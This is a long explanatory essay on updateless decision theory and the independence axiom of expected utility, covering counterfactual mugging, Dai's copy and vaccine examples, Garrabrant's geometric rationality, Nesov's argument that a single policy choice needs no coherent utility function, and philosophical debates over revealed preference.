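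We can try this by treating the two policies as lotteries. The agent is choosing between $100 for certain and an even chance of $10,100 or nothing, which is a single standard gamble. If having nothing has utility 0 and having $10,100 has utility 1, an expected-utility maximiser who pays must give $100 a utility of at most 1/2.

Many utility functions meet that condition. Linear utility gives $100 a value of about 0.01, and a utility equal to the square root of her balance gives it about 0.1. Changing Z could distinguish these two agents, because the square-root agent would pay only if the reward was more than $300. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of her balance would refuse any reward, since ending up with nothing is infinitely bad for her. An agent with no utility function might also pay, if she just picks the policy with the largest possible prize.

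A refusal is harder to interpret. The agent may be updateless and value $100 at 1/2 or more. Or she may have updated on tails, in which case her refusal shows only that she prefers $100 to nothing. An observer has to know which decision she was making to infer anything more about her utilities.

### Why paying doesn't violate independence

In the June discussion, Nesov claimed that the independence axiom is only an approximation, and that it fails for uncertainty of any kind because "possible worlds can trade with each other". Counterfactual mugging seems to support him. The agent prefers keeping $100 to losing it, but when we mix each of these with what happens on heads, she prefers the mixture that includes losing $100.

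The independence axiom applies only if we mix both options with the *same* third lottery. Here the agent compares these two:

- Pay: a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of gaining $10,000
- Refuse: a 50% chance of gaining nothing and a 50% chance of gaining nothing

The second halves differ because her policy on tails determines the prize on heads. To test independence, Omega would have to give her the same prize on heads whatever she would do on tails. An updateless agent who maximises expected utility would then refuse to pay, however large the prize. Her preferences between lotteries satisfy independence, as any expected-utility maximiser's do.

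Nesov's example of trade between worlds has the same structure. A coin toss determines whether agent A or agent B comes to exist. Suppose each can produce either a benefit of 1 for itself or a benefit of 3 for the other, even though the other exists only in the world that didn't happen. The expected gain for each agent's goals is 0.5 if each helps itself, and 1.5 if they can predict each other and each helps the other. A's choice affects what B does in the other world, so again the two lotteries have no common part. Another commenter replied to Nesov that if possible future states seem to interact, we have described them wrongly.

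The paying agent does give up the premise that Hammond calls consistency. She hands over $100 after tails, although she would keep it if that decision were the whole problem. In an ordinary decision tree, an expected-utility maximiser never faces this conflict, because what she would do on one branch doesn't change what happens on another. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction links the branches, which gives an agent a reason to choose whole policies even if her preferences satisfy independence.

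### Two copies and two vaccines

Dai's June post made a different argument against independence. It concerns indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. Someone might know every fact about a world that contains two copies of her and still not know which copy she is.

Dai accepts the usual argument for the axiom when an agent is uncertain about which world is real. Only one possible world is actual, so what happens in one needn't affect what she wants in another. But if two copies of the agent exist in the same world, both are actual, and she may care about how their results combine.

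In his example, someone copies you in your sleep. You and your clone wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. Dai gives no odds, so suppose that exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to work. You and your clone are in the same position, so you both press the same button.

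| Button | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one of you is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vaccine A | vaccine A | 50% |
| B | vaccine B | vaccine B | 50% |
| C | vaccine A | vaccine B | 100% |

You should therefore press C. Dai's objection to independence appears when we treat "I am the original" like the result of a coin toss. Let p be its probability, let A stand for "I get vaccine A", and let B stand for "I get vaccine B". According to the axiom, whether A is better than B shouldn't depend on what we mix them with. So these two statements must be both true or both false:

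- pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A
- pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B

In each mixture, the first term is what the original gets and the second is what the clone gets. The first statement is false because giving both of you vaccine A protects someone only half the time, while giving you different vaccines always protects someone. The second statement is true for the same reason, so what you want for one copy depends on what the other gets.

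A commenter complained that this derivation assumes you prefer A to B, when Dai had said that such a preference makes no sense here. But the derivation doesn't need that assumption, because the axiom would require the two statements to agree whichever way you ranked A and B.

### Whether Dai described the options correctly

Other commenters thought the problem came from how Dai had described the options. One argued that being at a different location is just being in a different state of the world, so we can calculate a utility for each state as usual. Another turned the example into a game in which two people in separate rooms win $100 each if they press buttons for different numbers, and asked what was so interesting about it.

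Dai told the first commenter that one world can contain both copies, and that you could be either of them. The commenter replied that you should then treat the other copy like any other agent. Dai told the second commenter that the game is easy to solve because game theory accounts for how the players' choices interact. But the solution never uses the probability of being in a particular room, and Dai asked what such a probability means if we can solve the problem without it.

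His original post had already considered describing the outcomes more fully. If pressing A leads to "both of us get vaccine A", the consequence is the same whichever copy you are. We can then assign a utility to each outcome for the pair and choose C, but the calculation no longer uses p.

Nesov explained the difference by counting. With three buttons in each room, there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, but only 3 + 3 = 6 possibilities if we describe each room separately. We can't always express preferences about the combinations by giving each of the six a value and adding them. In the vaccine case, vaccine B is better for the clone when the original gets A and worse when the original gets B, so adding a separate value for each copy can't express the preference.

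A further example in the comments involves uncertainty about time. You enter a room twice, and someone erases your memory in between, so you press the same button both times. Button X pays $100 with probability p on each visit. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but it can pay only once. Since $150 is more than $100, independence might seem to favour Y for every p. The expected totals are

- X: 2p · $100
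- Y: (2p − p²) · $150

Y is better only if p is below 2/3. The commenter pointed out that independence doesn't apply, because Y's chance of paying on a given visit isn't p. There is a 50% chance that this is your second visit, and if it is, Y has already paid with probability p. Y therefore pays with probability p · (1 − p/2), so X and Y aren't mixtures in the same proportions.

The commenters' defence of the independence axiom succeeds, because these agents can satisfy it once we describe the outcomes and their chances completely. But Dai's doubt about probabilities remains. The theorems that derive utilities from choices require probabilities over branches that the agent can value separately, and "I am the original" doesn't provide one when the agent cares about both copies together.

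### Preferences about several worlds at once

Dai asked what kind of decision theory could handle such cases. Nesov suggested evaluating whole strategies, "so that there is only one global decision". Uncertainty about which copy you are then becomes a requirement that a strategy choose the same action in situations you can't tell apart. UDT, which Dai published two months later, treats the vaccine problem this way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts the idea as "You're all your copies at once." In the vaccine problem, both copies receive the same input, so the algorithm only has to compare three outputs.

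Dai's later posts confirm that such problems led him to the theory. His 2012 *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* starts with indexical uncertainty and Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't tell which waking it is. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalls that he originally went updateless because of anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence and position in the world.

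His August post also allows an agent's preferences about one possible world to depend on what happens in another. In general, the utility function applies to a list of histories, one for each world the agent cares about. We can replace this function with a probability for each world and a utility for what happens there only if the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others.

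In counterfactual mugging, for example, paying leaves the agent with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, while refusing leaves her with $100 either way. An agent who values the two worlds separately can add up their utilities, each weighted by one half. But Dai's design also allows an agent who judges each policy by the lower of its two balances. She would refuse to pay, and her ranking would not depend on the coin's 50% chance.

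Even this agent may still be uncertain, because she may not be able to work out what a program such as Omega's predictor will do. Dai has her maximise expected utility over the possible answers, but he gives no argument for this rule and calls it "a temporary placeholder" until someone finds out how to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

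## From 2022: the argument that one decision gives no reason for expected utility

In Dai's theory, the agent maximises expected utility, though he called part of that rule a placeholder. In December 2022 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant argued in a LessWrong comment that an updateless agent doesn't need a utility function. In the discussion that followed, Nesov gave a different argument for a similar conclusion. He pointed out that expected utility comes from requiring decisions to be coherent with each other, and that an agent who chooses a whole policy makes only one decision.

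### Worlds that an observation rules out

Garrabrant was criticising Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which includes a money pump against agents who violate independence, much like the one with the broker and the die. An agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but she prefers the gamble when either option pays out only if a coin lands heads. She pays a penny to switch to the gamble before the toss and, if the coin lands heads, another penny to switch back.

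She makes the second payment only if she treats her situation after the toss as a fresh choice between a sure million and a 90% chance of 5 million. Garrabrant objects that this ignores the worlds where the coin landed the other way. An updateless agent still counts them. She picked the gamble as part of a plan for both results and still judges it by that plan after the toss, so she keeps her second penny.

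Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that agents stop caring about the worlds their observations rule out. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a passage in which he says the discovery of updatelessness should have shown people that "all of utility theory is wrong". He qualified this in a later comment, saying that rational agents may have a utility function but don't have to.

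He was most confident of a narrower claim, that anyone who accepts this kind of argument for independence should also accept the arguments for updating on everything they observe. But an agent who updates on everything isn't reflectively stable, meaning that she would change how she makes decisions if she could. For example, before Omega tosses its coin, she would want to turn herself into someone who pays.

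McClennen and Machina had rejected the same step in the money pump more than thirty years earlier. Garrabrant adds a challenge for people who think an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. They already believe the agent should care about a branch that didn't occur, so they can't defend independence by assuming she shouldn't.

### Alice, Bob and three cities

Because counterfactual mugging doesn't violate independence, Garrabrant needed another example of what an updateless agent without a utility function might look like. He had described one in an earlier post. The agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options.

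Bob then hears about a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of an offer, and they agree to move to California if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Since Bob will probably get what he wants, they think it's fair for Alice to get her way if the offer doesn't come.

Garrabrant gives no utilities for Alice and Bob. The numbers here are illustrative:

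| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the couple ranks options by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.286 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

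For example, Alice's 0.34 is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5. Boston is better than Atlanta when they have no chance of California, but Atlanta is the better fallback when they have an 80% chance. With these numbers, the better fallback changes from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of an offer rises above 5/16, or about 31%.

Multiplying expected utilities in this way is a form of Nash bargaining, which *unpacking geometric rationality* describes as a standard way for two expected-utility maximisers to work together. The product is small if either expected utility is small, so the rule favours whoever would otherwise do badly.

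Garrabrant's general definition covers any number of utility functions, all with values in a fixed interval. Each function uᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A ranking of lotteries is *geometrically rational* if it orders every lottery L by

G(L) = (expected u₁ under L)^w₁ × (expected u₂ under L)^w₂ × …

If one function has all the weight, this is expected utility. If Alice and Bob each have a weight of 1/2, G is the square root of the product in the table, so it gives the same ranking as the product.

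The formula takes an ordinary average over outcomes and uses the geometric mean only to combine the utility functions. One reader asked why Garrabrant didn't use the geometric mean for both. If he did, the couple would rank lotteries by an expected sum of logarithms. That is expected utility with a different utility function, so their ranking would satisfy independence.

A broker might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the job falls through, then offering to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They refuse because they are still following the plan they thought was fair. Garrabrant adds that they could behave the same way without having made a plan. Suppose they accept the California job without discussing a fallback, and the employer withdraws the offer overnight. They can ask what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it, and move to Atlanta.

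### Which choice breaks the axiom

If we see only one of the couple's choices, we can fit a utility function to it. Choosing Boston over Atlanta fits any function with u(Boston) > u(Atlanta). Choosing Atlanta as the fallback requires

0.8 · u(California) + 0.2 · u(Atlanta) > 0.8 · u(California) + 0.2 · u(Boston)

The California terms cancel, which leaves u(Atlanta) > u(Boston). Many utility functions satisfy this condition too, but none satisfies both conditions. So the two choices violate independence only when taken together.

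An observer might instead assume that the couple maximises a weighted average of Alice's and Bob's utilities, and try to work out Alice's weight. If he sees them choose Boston over Atlanta, he will conclude that her weight is at most 60%. If he sees them choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, he will conclude that it is between 60% and 80%. (Above 80%, they would turn down California for Atlanta.)

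Geometric rationality can also conflict with expected utility in a single choice, if the options include lotteries. If California is unavailable, the couple's best option is a lottery with a 1/12 chance of Atlanta and an 11/12 chance of Boston. Its product is 0.1504, slightly more than Boston's 0.15. Like the mother with one treat, they strictly prefer the lottery to either of its outcomes, and no utility function over the two cities allows that.

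Dai had described a starker case in a mailing-list post. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. They could merge into a new AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, but it would pursue only the goal with the higher weighted expected utility, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. A fair coin toss between the goals would give each AI an expected utility of up to 0.5. The product of their expected utilities would then be up to 0.25, compared with 0 for any definite outcome.

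A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested that the two AIs could toss the coin first, then build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser for whichever goal won. That would work, and the new AI would have a utility function, but the decision to toss the coin would still express a strict preference for the lottery over either of its outcomes.

### One person with two aims

Some readers objected that a couple's way of settling disagreements isn't a preference. One cited the economist John Harsanyi's proof, from the 1950s, that a group's ranking must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities under certain conditions. But one of those conditions is that the group itself satisfies the expected-utility axioms, so the proof can't show that the group should satisfy them.

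Another reader thought Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which could leave both of them better off. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and make the transfer afterwards. He chose a decision as big as where to live because compensation for it might not be possible.

He also thinks that one person can have competing preferences in the way that a couple does. In another of his examples, someone wants to save the world and also wants to play video games. She might be in any of five equally likely worlds, where an hour of work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. Her desire to save the world has a weight of 2/3 and her desire to play has a weight of 1/3. If pᵢ is the share of her time that she spends working in world i, she maximises

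(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)² · (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)

Her best policy is to work all the time in the last three worlds and play all the time in the first two. This gives totals of 12 for good done and 2 for play.

Suppose she instead found out which world she was in and balanced the two desires there. She would maximise p² · (1 − p) in each world, because the amount of good per hour is a constant factor within that world. She would then spend two-thirds of her time working in every world, for totals of 10 and about 1.67. Both totals are lower, so whatever weights she gives the two desires, she has a reason to choose her policy before she learns which world she is in.

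Her choice of policy also looks more like expected utility than her choices after updating would. Someone who valued a unit of good at between 1/3 and 1/2 of an hour's play would choose the same policy. But someone who valued work and play at fixed rates would split her time between them in a known world only if she were exactly indifferent.

### Nesov's argument

Garrabrant argues that an updateless agent can violate independence without being exploited. Nesov's argument suggests that the agent never gets the chance to violate it. We can set it out in steps:

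1. Coherence is a relation between several decisions, made in different possible situations.
2. An updateless agent makes one decision, its choice of policy. Its later actions carry out that decision.
3. The agent therefore has no other decision for this one to be coherent with.
4. The reason for preferences to have expected-utility form is that decisions should be coherent with one another.
5. An updateless agent's preferences therefore have no reason to take that form.

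Nesov made this argument in two comments. One is in the discussion below Garrabrant's comment, so it can't be earlier than December 2022. The other is on *You're Not One "You"*, a post about disagreements between decision theories. The post mentions its author's resolution to write more that year, which suggests January 2023.

In the first comment, Nesov argues that the agent picks only one lottery from one menu. He is responding to the objection that each policy leads to a lottery, so the agent chooses among lotteries just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent does. We could ask what the agent would pick if someone suddenly prohibited most of the policies, but he thinks this would be a different situation from the one it is in.

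Another participant developed this point by considering an updateless agent, whose fixed prior sets the probability of each possible world. The agent's choice of policy determines what happens in each world but doesn't change those probabilities. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require the agent to rank lotteries with every possible set of probabilities. The participant saw no reason rationality would require an agent with a fixed prior to have coherent preferences about what it would do with a different one.

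In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob choose Boston over Atlanta when the chance of California is zero, but choose Atlanta as the fallback when that chance is 80%. Violating independence requires both choices. By Nesov's argument, if their prior gives California an 80% chance and they never update, they make only the second choice.

Garrabrant told Nesov that this sounded right, and that it made expected utility a strange way to formalise updateless decision theory. But Nesov's argument goes further than Garrabrant's suggestion that an updateless agent could start with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. It also applies to completeness and transitivity, since an agent that makes only one choice doesn't need to rank the options it rejects and can't choose in a cycle.

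In a separate discussion, one commenter suggested that independence might be a special case. The money pump argument for independence relies on an agent updating on new information, such as the result of a coin toss. The money pump argument against cyclic preferences needs no new information, so Garrabrant's objection to updating doesn't apply to it. Anyone who finds Nesov's argument convincing has to decide whether to give up the usual argument for transitivity as well.

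### A plan that fits a utility function anyway

One reply is that an updateless agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser whatever its preferences are. In the discussion about money pumps, a commenter argued that any single sequence of actions by a resolute chooser could have come from an agent with a utility function over outcomes. The couple's plan, for example, fits any utility function that ranks California first and Atlanta second.

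Another commenter answered with the example of an agent who has cyclic preferences. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and A⁻ is a slightly worse version of A that she still prefers to B. She resolves to avoid the money pump, so at the last trade she keeps B and turns down A⁻. But if B and A⁻ were her only options from the start, she would pick A⁻. A utility function that fits both choices would have to rank B above A⁻ and A⁻ above B.

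The two commenters' claims are compatible, since one is about what the agent does in a single tree and the other is about what she would do in several. Nesov's argument concerns the single tree. A utility function usually fits the agent's choice there, but that doesn't give her a reason to have preferences of that form. Similarly, Wald's complete class theorem doesn't mean that the agent who chose option B for its worst case has a prior. Some single choices don't fit any utility function. If California were ruled out and the menu included lotteries between Atlanta and Boston, the couple's one choice would conflict with every utility function over the two cities.

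### Whether updatelessness presupposes independence

In a second reply, a commenter argued the reverse, that an updateless agent must already accept independence because its choices would otherwise be inconsistent over time.

The couple are a counterexample because they rank the available plans, pick the best and follow it, so their actions match their plan even though their ranking violates independence. Resolute choosers do the same, and the method works with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, as long as one of the available lotteries ranks highest. Hammond's theorem also assumes that an agent at a decision node chooses as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem, and updateless agents reject this premise.

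A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* made a better version of this objection. He argued that updateless decision theory may violate a common-sense idea of independence when we look at one action at a time, but still satisfies the axiom when applied to choices between policies. That is true of the theory as Dai wrote it. But Garrabrant distinguishes that theory from updatelessness, by which he means only that an agent doesn't discard possible worlds when it makes an observation. Dai's agents satisfy independence because he gave them a utility function, and their being updateless doesn't explain why they should have one.

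In a reply to the same essay, Dai said that questioning independence was part of what led him to his theory. As far as he knew, the problem his placeholder stood in for was still open.

Later work has mostly kept expected utility as a placeholder. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) sketches results about which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. The agents in these results maximise expected utility, so we can't conclude from them that an updateless agent with other preferences would be less stable.

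### Utilities that depend on the job offer

The third reply is that Alice and Bob don't violate independence, because their utilities can depend on whether Bob got the job offer. A commenter proposed using Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. With our numbers, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and the plan with Boston is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The couple therefore choose Atlanta, and they have an ordinary utility function over cities and job offers.

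The commenter found this more natural than Garrabrant's account, in which the couple's preferences between cities depend on how likely they thought California was. He argued that people care about what happens in the world and that their values shouldn't change with their beliefs.

The commenter's proposal explains the plan but not the couple's other choice. Bob also had no job offer when California was never a possibility, so under the proposal the couple would use Alice's utilities and move to Atlanta, but they choose Boston. To fit both choices, the utility function would have to distinguish "no offer, after an 80% chance of one" from "no offer, and never any chance". It would also have to treat a 20% chance differently from an 80% chance, because after a 20% chance they would fall back on Boston. The couple's values would then depend on probabilities again, which he wanted to avoid.

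We could still include those probabilities in the outcomes. Garrabrant says that the couple's preference for fairness is about what happens in other possible worlds, and we can treat "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance of California" as a separate outcome. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if outcomes can include anything about how a decision arose, no behaviour could violate independence.

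The commenter's original proposal is enough for a couple who make only one plan. The chance of an offer is fixed at 80%, and they never choose between Atlanta and Boston alone, so a utility function that depends on the offer fits everything they do. The reply therefore works best in the case Nesov describes, but it gives the couple no reason to have that utility function instead of a concern for fairness.

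### Reasons that don't depend on coherence

The fourth step of Nesov's argument is weaker than these replies suggest. It assumes that coherence between decisions is the only reason for expected utility, but people have proposed other reasons.

One argument comes from a 2012 post by Benja Fallenstein, which *On The Independence Axiom* calls the most rigorous defence of expected utility on LessWrong. Fallenstein imagines a genie that, like an updateless agent, makes a single decision. It chooses a complete plan on someone's behalf, specifying what to do in every possible situation. To argue that the genie should satisfy independence, she compares the axiom to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other result wouldn't make it look worse, then the plan should already look better.

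The couple's two plans are equally good if the offer comes. If it doesn't, a couple who compared the cities afresh would prefer Boston. Under this rule, they should therefore prefer the plan with Boston from the start. But this assumes that the couple would update on the bad news. An updateless couple would still prefer Atlanta after hearing it, so the plan with Boston wouldn't look better to them in either case. Garrabrant's criticism of money pumps therefore applies here too, even though nobody is trading.

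A 2009 post by Stuart Armstrong gives a reason that doesn't depend on updating. Armstrong considers an agent who doesn't accept the independence axiom but expects to face many lotteries. If the lotteries are independent, their payoffs add up, and none of them varies too widely, the total will usually be close to its average. An agent who isn't fond of risk should then judge the lotteries almost entirely by their averages.

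An updateless agent can face many lotteries in one decision. Suppose its policy covers a thousand independent bets, each with an equal chance of winning $3 or losing $1. Taking them all amounts to a single lottery with an average gain of $1,000 and a standard deviation of about $63. Almost any agent that wants money would take it, including many that would refuse one of the bets on its own. We might conclude from such an agent's policy that it was maximising expected money on each bet.

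Armstrong's result therefore gives an agent with one decision some reason to behave like an expected-utility maximiser when its policy covers many small, separate gambles. That reason disappears when the stakes are large or the gambles are linked. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that the reason also disappears when gains multiply rather than add, as an investor's gains do when they are reinvested. Alice and Bob are making one large decision about where to live, so they can't rely on averaging over many gambles.

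### The missing concept of coherence

Nesov thinks that some kind of coherence belongs in any decision theory, though he doesn't know exactly what kind, and that this is a reason to look for something other than pure updatelessness. He regards both expected utility theory and updatelessness as incomplete, because the first updates when it shouldn't and the second has no concept of coherence. In his view, neither can therefore refute the other, and expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness is. He did not conclude that decision theorists should give up expected utility and keep updatelessness.

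In a comment on *You're Not One "You"*, Nesov says that an updateless agent's individual actions, such as handing $100 to Omega, can look wrong by its supposed utility function and make sense only as parts of a policy. They belong together because one decision produced them all. The actions of an agent who updates come from many decisions, so if they are coherent, something else must connect them. Nesov suggests that this could be an entity with consistent preferences that extends beyond the scope of any single updateless decision. He doesn't say how we would identify such an entity or what form its preferences would take.

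Demski has since tried to combine the two approaches in *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides its prior into several hypotheses and works out how well each would do if the agent simply updated. It then applies Nash bargaining, with hypotheses in place of Alice and Bob, choosing the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that baseline.

The result depends on how the agent divides its prior. Suppose the two hypotheses in counterfactual mugging are "heads" and "tails". An agent that updates refuses to pay, so the baseline is zero under both. Paying would lose $100 under "tails", so the agent refuses. If the hypotheses are about something else and the coin is fair under each, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under every hypothesis, so the agent pays.

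Demski's later essay *coherent care* argues that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose. He suggests that one way to test for this is to check that no other way of deciding would be better according to some of the agent's decision points and no worse according to the rest. But he describes the agent as already having probabilities and utilities at each decision point. This kind of coherence can reconcile the agent's utility functions at different points, but it doesn't explain why the agent should have them.

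## The dispute to 2026: whether hypothetical choices and parts of a policy count

Nesov's argument depends on counting the selection of a policy as an updateless agent's only decision. But we might also count what the agent would have picked from menus it never faces, if it has preferences about those menus. Or we might count the policy itself as many choices, one for each observation it covers.

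### Banning policies

The walker had four policies to choose from and chose to follow the forecast. To learn how she ranks the other three, we could ask what she would choose if her only options were always taking the umbrella and never taking it.

Nesov objects that this question describes an odd series of events. The agent's preferences are already settled when someone suddenly prohibits most policies. The agent then updates on the fact that only a few remain, and picks one. None of this happens to an updateless agent, which doesn't update.

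If the agent instead considered such bans in advance, as things it might observe, its policy would specify what to do under each one. But if the agent gave a ban no chance of happening, every instruction for that ban would be equally good, as on the zero-probability branches that Hammond removed from his trees. We could then learn nothing about the agent's preferences from the instruction we found.

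If the bans have some chance of happening, the instructions matter, but they may not fit a ranking. Suppose a parent has one treat and three children, Abbie, Ben and Cleo. Two of them will come home first, with each pair equally likely, and one of those two will get the treat. The parent decides in advance to choose Abbie over Ben, Ben over Cleo, and Cleo over Abbie. These choices form a cycle, but they give each child a 1/3 chance of the treat. A strict ranking would give the top child a 2/3 chance, the middle child 1/3 and the bottom child none. A parent who wants to be fair therefore has good reason to plan a cycle. The instructions for different menus reveal a ranking only if the parent cares about what happens on each menu separately.

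### Preferences as patterns of choice

How much we need hypothetical menus depends on what a preference is. On the behaviourist reading, common in economics, preferring A to B just means that one chooses A over B, or would if offered both. Utilities and probabilities are then a convenient way to describe a pattern of choices. This reading makes completeness easy to satisfy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent who has to pick something from every menu automatically has complete preferences in this sense.

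The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behaviourist reading because it makes decision theory more general. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long calculation, and researchers have also applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons. Without assumptions about what causes a choice, the theory can cover all these cases, as long as the choices are consistent.

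Thoma's main argument concerns how detailed the objects of preference are in decision theory. We usually explain people's actions by citing simple desires, such as wanting coffee. But a preference in decision theory may be about drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when the person isn't running late and there is enough left for their flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a separate attitude to every option this detailed, even when they act deliberately and for reasons.

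Policies are more detailed still, since each one fixes an action for every possible observation. Someone who picks one of the 1,024 policies in the fire alarm problem probably has no attitude to most pairs of the other policies. A behaviourist can still say she prefers one policy in a pair to the other, provided there is a fact about which she would choose.

But Nesov's objection makes it unclear what that fact would be. In an earlier paper, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts that a behaviourist has to take some account of the agent's mind when describing her options. If the walker's beliefs change when she hears about a ban, "always take the umbrella" may then be a different option for her. In that case, her choice after the ban would not show how she ranked the original options.

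Some comparisons can't correspond to any choice. Thoma's survey chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing an orange with "an apple when the alternative is a banana". Nobody could offer an agent this pair, because the second option exists only when the alternative is a banana. The philosopher John Broome calls preferences between such options "impractical". If Nesov is right that a ban creates a new situation, then an updateless agent's preferences among the policies it rejects are all impractical, and a behaviourist has no choices from which to define them.

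### Preferences as states of mind

Most philosophers and decision theorists favour a mentalist reading of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. On this reading, a preference is an attitude, typically a judgement that one option is better than another, and it explains the agent's choices. An agent can have such an attitude to two options without ever choosing between them. The walker might think always taking the umbrella is better than never taking it, even though she plans to do neither.

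Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that economists should treat preferences as real for the same reason that physicists treat electrons as real. Their argument has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions refer to things that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories refer to are real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
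3. Economics is a normal science.

They also distinguish the claim that choices are the only *evidence* economists should use from the claim that economic theories are *about* nothing except choices. Economists often conflate the two, though the second doesn't follow from the first. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived.

An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows why the difference matters. A dinner guest takes the medium apple when the host offers a large, a medium and a small one. When the large one is gone, he takes the small one instead of the medium one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. He might have a complicated ranking of apples in different situations, or he might like large apples but avoid taking the largest one out of politeness. Both explanations fit his choices at dinner, but they may predict different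 choices elsewhere and different answers if we ask him why he chose as he did.

If Dietrich and List are right, an agent that makes only one choice may still have further preferences, and we could look for other evidence of them. Dai's updateless algorithm is an unusually clear case because it calculates an expected utility for every policy before returning the best one. Anyone who could inspect the calculation would find a complete ranking of the policies, although the agent acts on only one.

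But their argument gives us less reason to attribute a utility function to an agent if we know only which policy it chose. Dietrich and List accept that we shouldn't postulate more than we need to explain the evidence. A utility function can explain thousands of a person's choices at once. If we have only one choice to explain, we could just as well suppose that the agent followed a simple rule, or had an attitude to the chosen policy and none to the rest.

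The philosophical debate remains open. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that three strategies for defending the behaviourist reading all fail.

### Whether dispositions have to be coherent

Even if an agent has preferences about menus it never faces, it may not need to make them coherent. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that we need the behaviourist reading to say how they ought to choose.

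Nesov's argument is about how agents ought to choose. Thoma's survey explains what expected utility theory can require of them under different interpretations of utility. If a utility function only summarises an agent's preferences, then telling her to maximise expected utility can only mean telling her to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. The axioms constrain preferences across many options, so a single choice gives her little opportunity to violate them. If utilities measure how strongly she desires things, she can follow the instruction even in a single decision, but we then need a reason for her to do so, which the representation theorems don't provide.

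The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed such a reason, which Thoma's survey summarises. If utility measures everything an agent cares about, it seems plausible that she should pick the option with the highest estimated utility. He uses a result from the statistician Bruno de Finetti to argue that the best estimate is the expected utility.

For example, suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5. A bet is worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and she estimates its utility at 0.3. We can measure her total error by squaring each number's distance from the truth and adding the squares. Her error is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 if it rains and 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 if it doesn't. If she had used 0.4 for both numbers, her error would have been 0.72 with rain and 0.32 without, so she would have been more accurate either way.

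This argument doesn't depend on the agent making several choices, so it could apply to an updateless agent. But it assumes that the agent has numerical utilities and should be guided by an estimate of how much utility she will get. An agent who wants to protect herself against the worst case could accept that expected utility is the most accurate estimate and still prefer a safer option.

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, gives a reason to doubt that hypothetical choices have to be coherent. He distinguishes a disposition to form an attitude from the attitude itself. Someone might be disposed to become 70% confident of a claim in one situation and 40% confident of its negation in another. Holding both attitudes at once would be irrational, because her confidence levels would add up to more than 100%. But Wedgwood thinks it isn't clearly irrational to have both dispositions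 if she never acts on them at the same time.

The same may be true of choices. An agent may be disposed to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered each pair. If it is never offered any of these pairs, the cycle never becomes part of its actual attitudes. Wedgwood concludes that the preferences in expected utility theory must be actual ones. But he doubts that anyone could have as many as the theorems require, because having an attitude to two options takes some mental effort and the theorems require infinitely many options.

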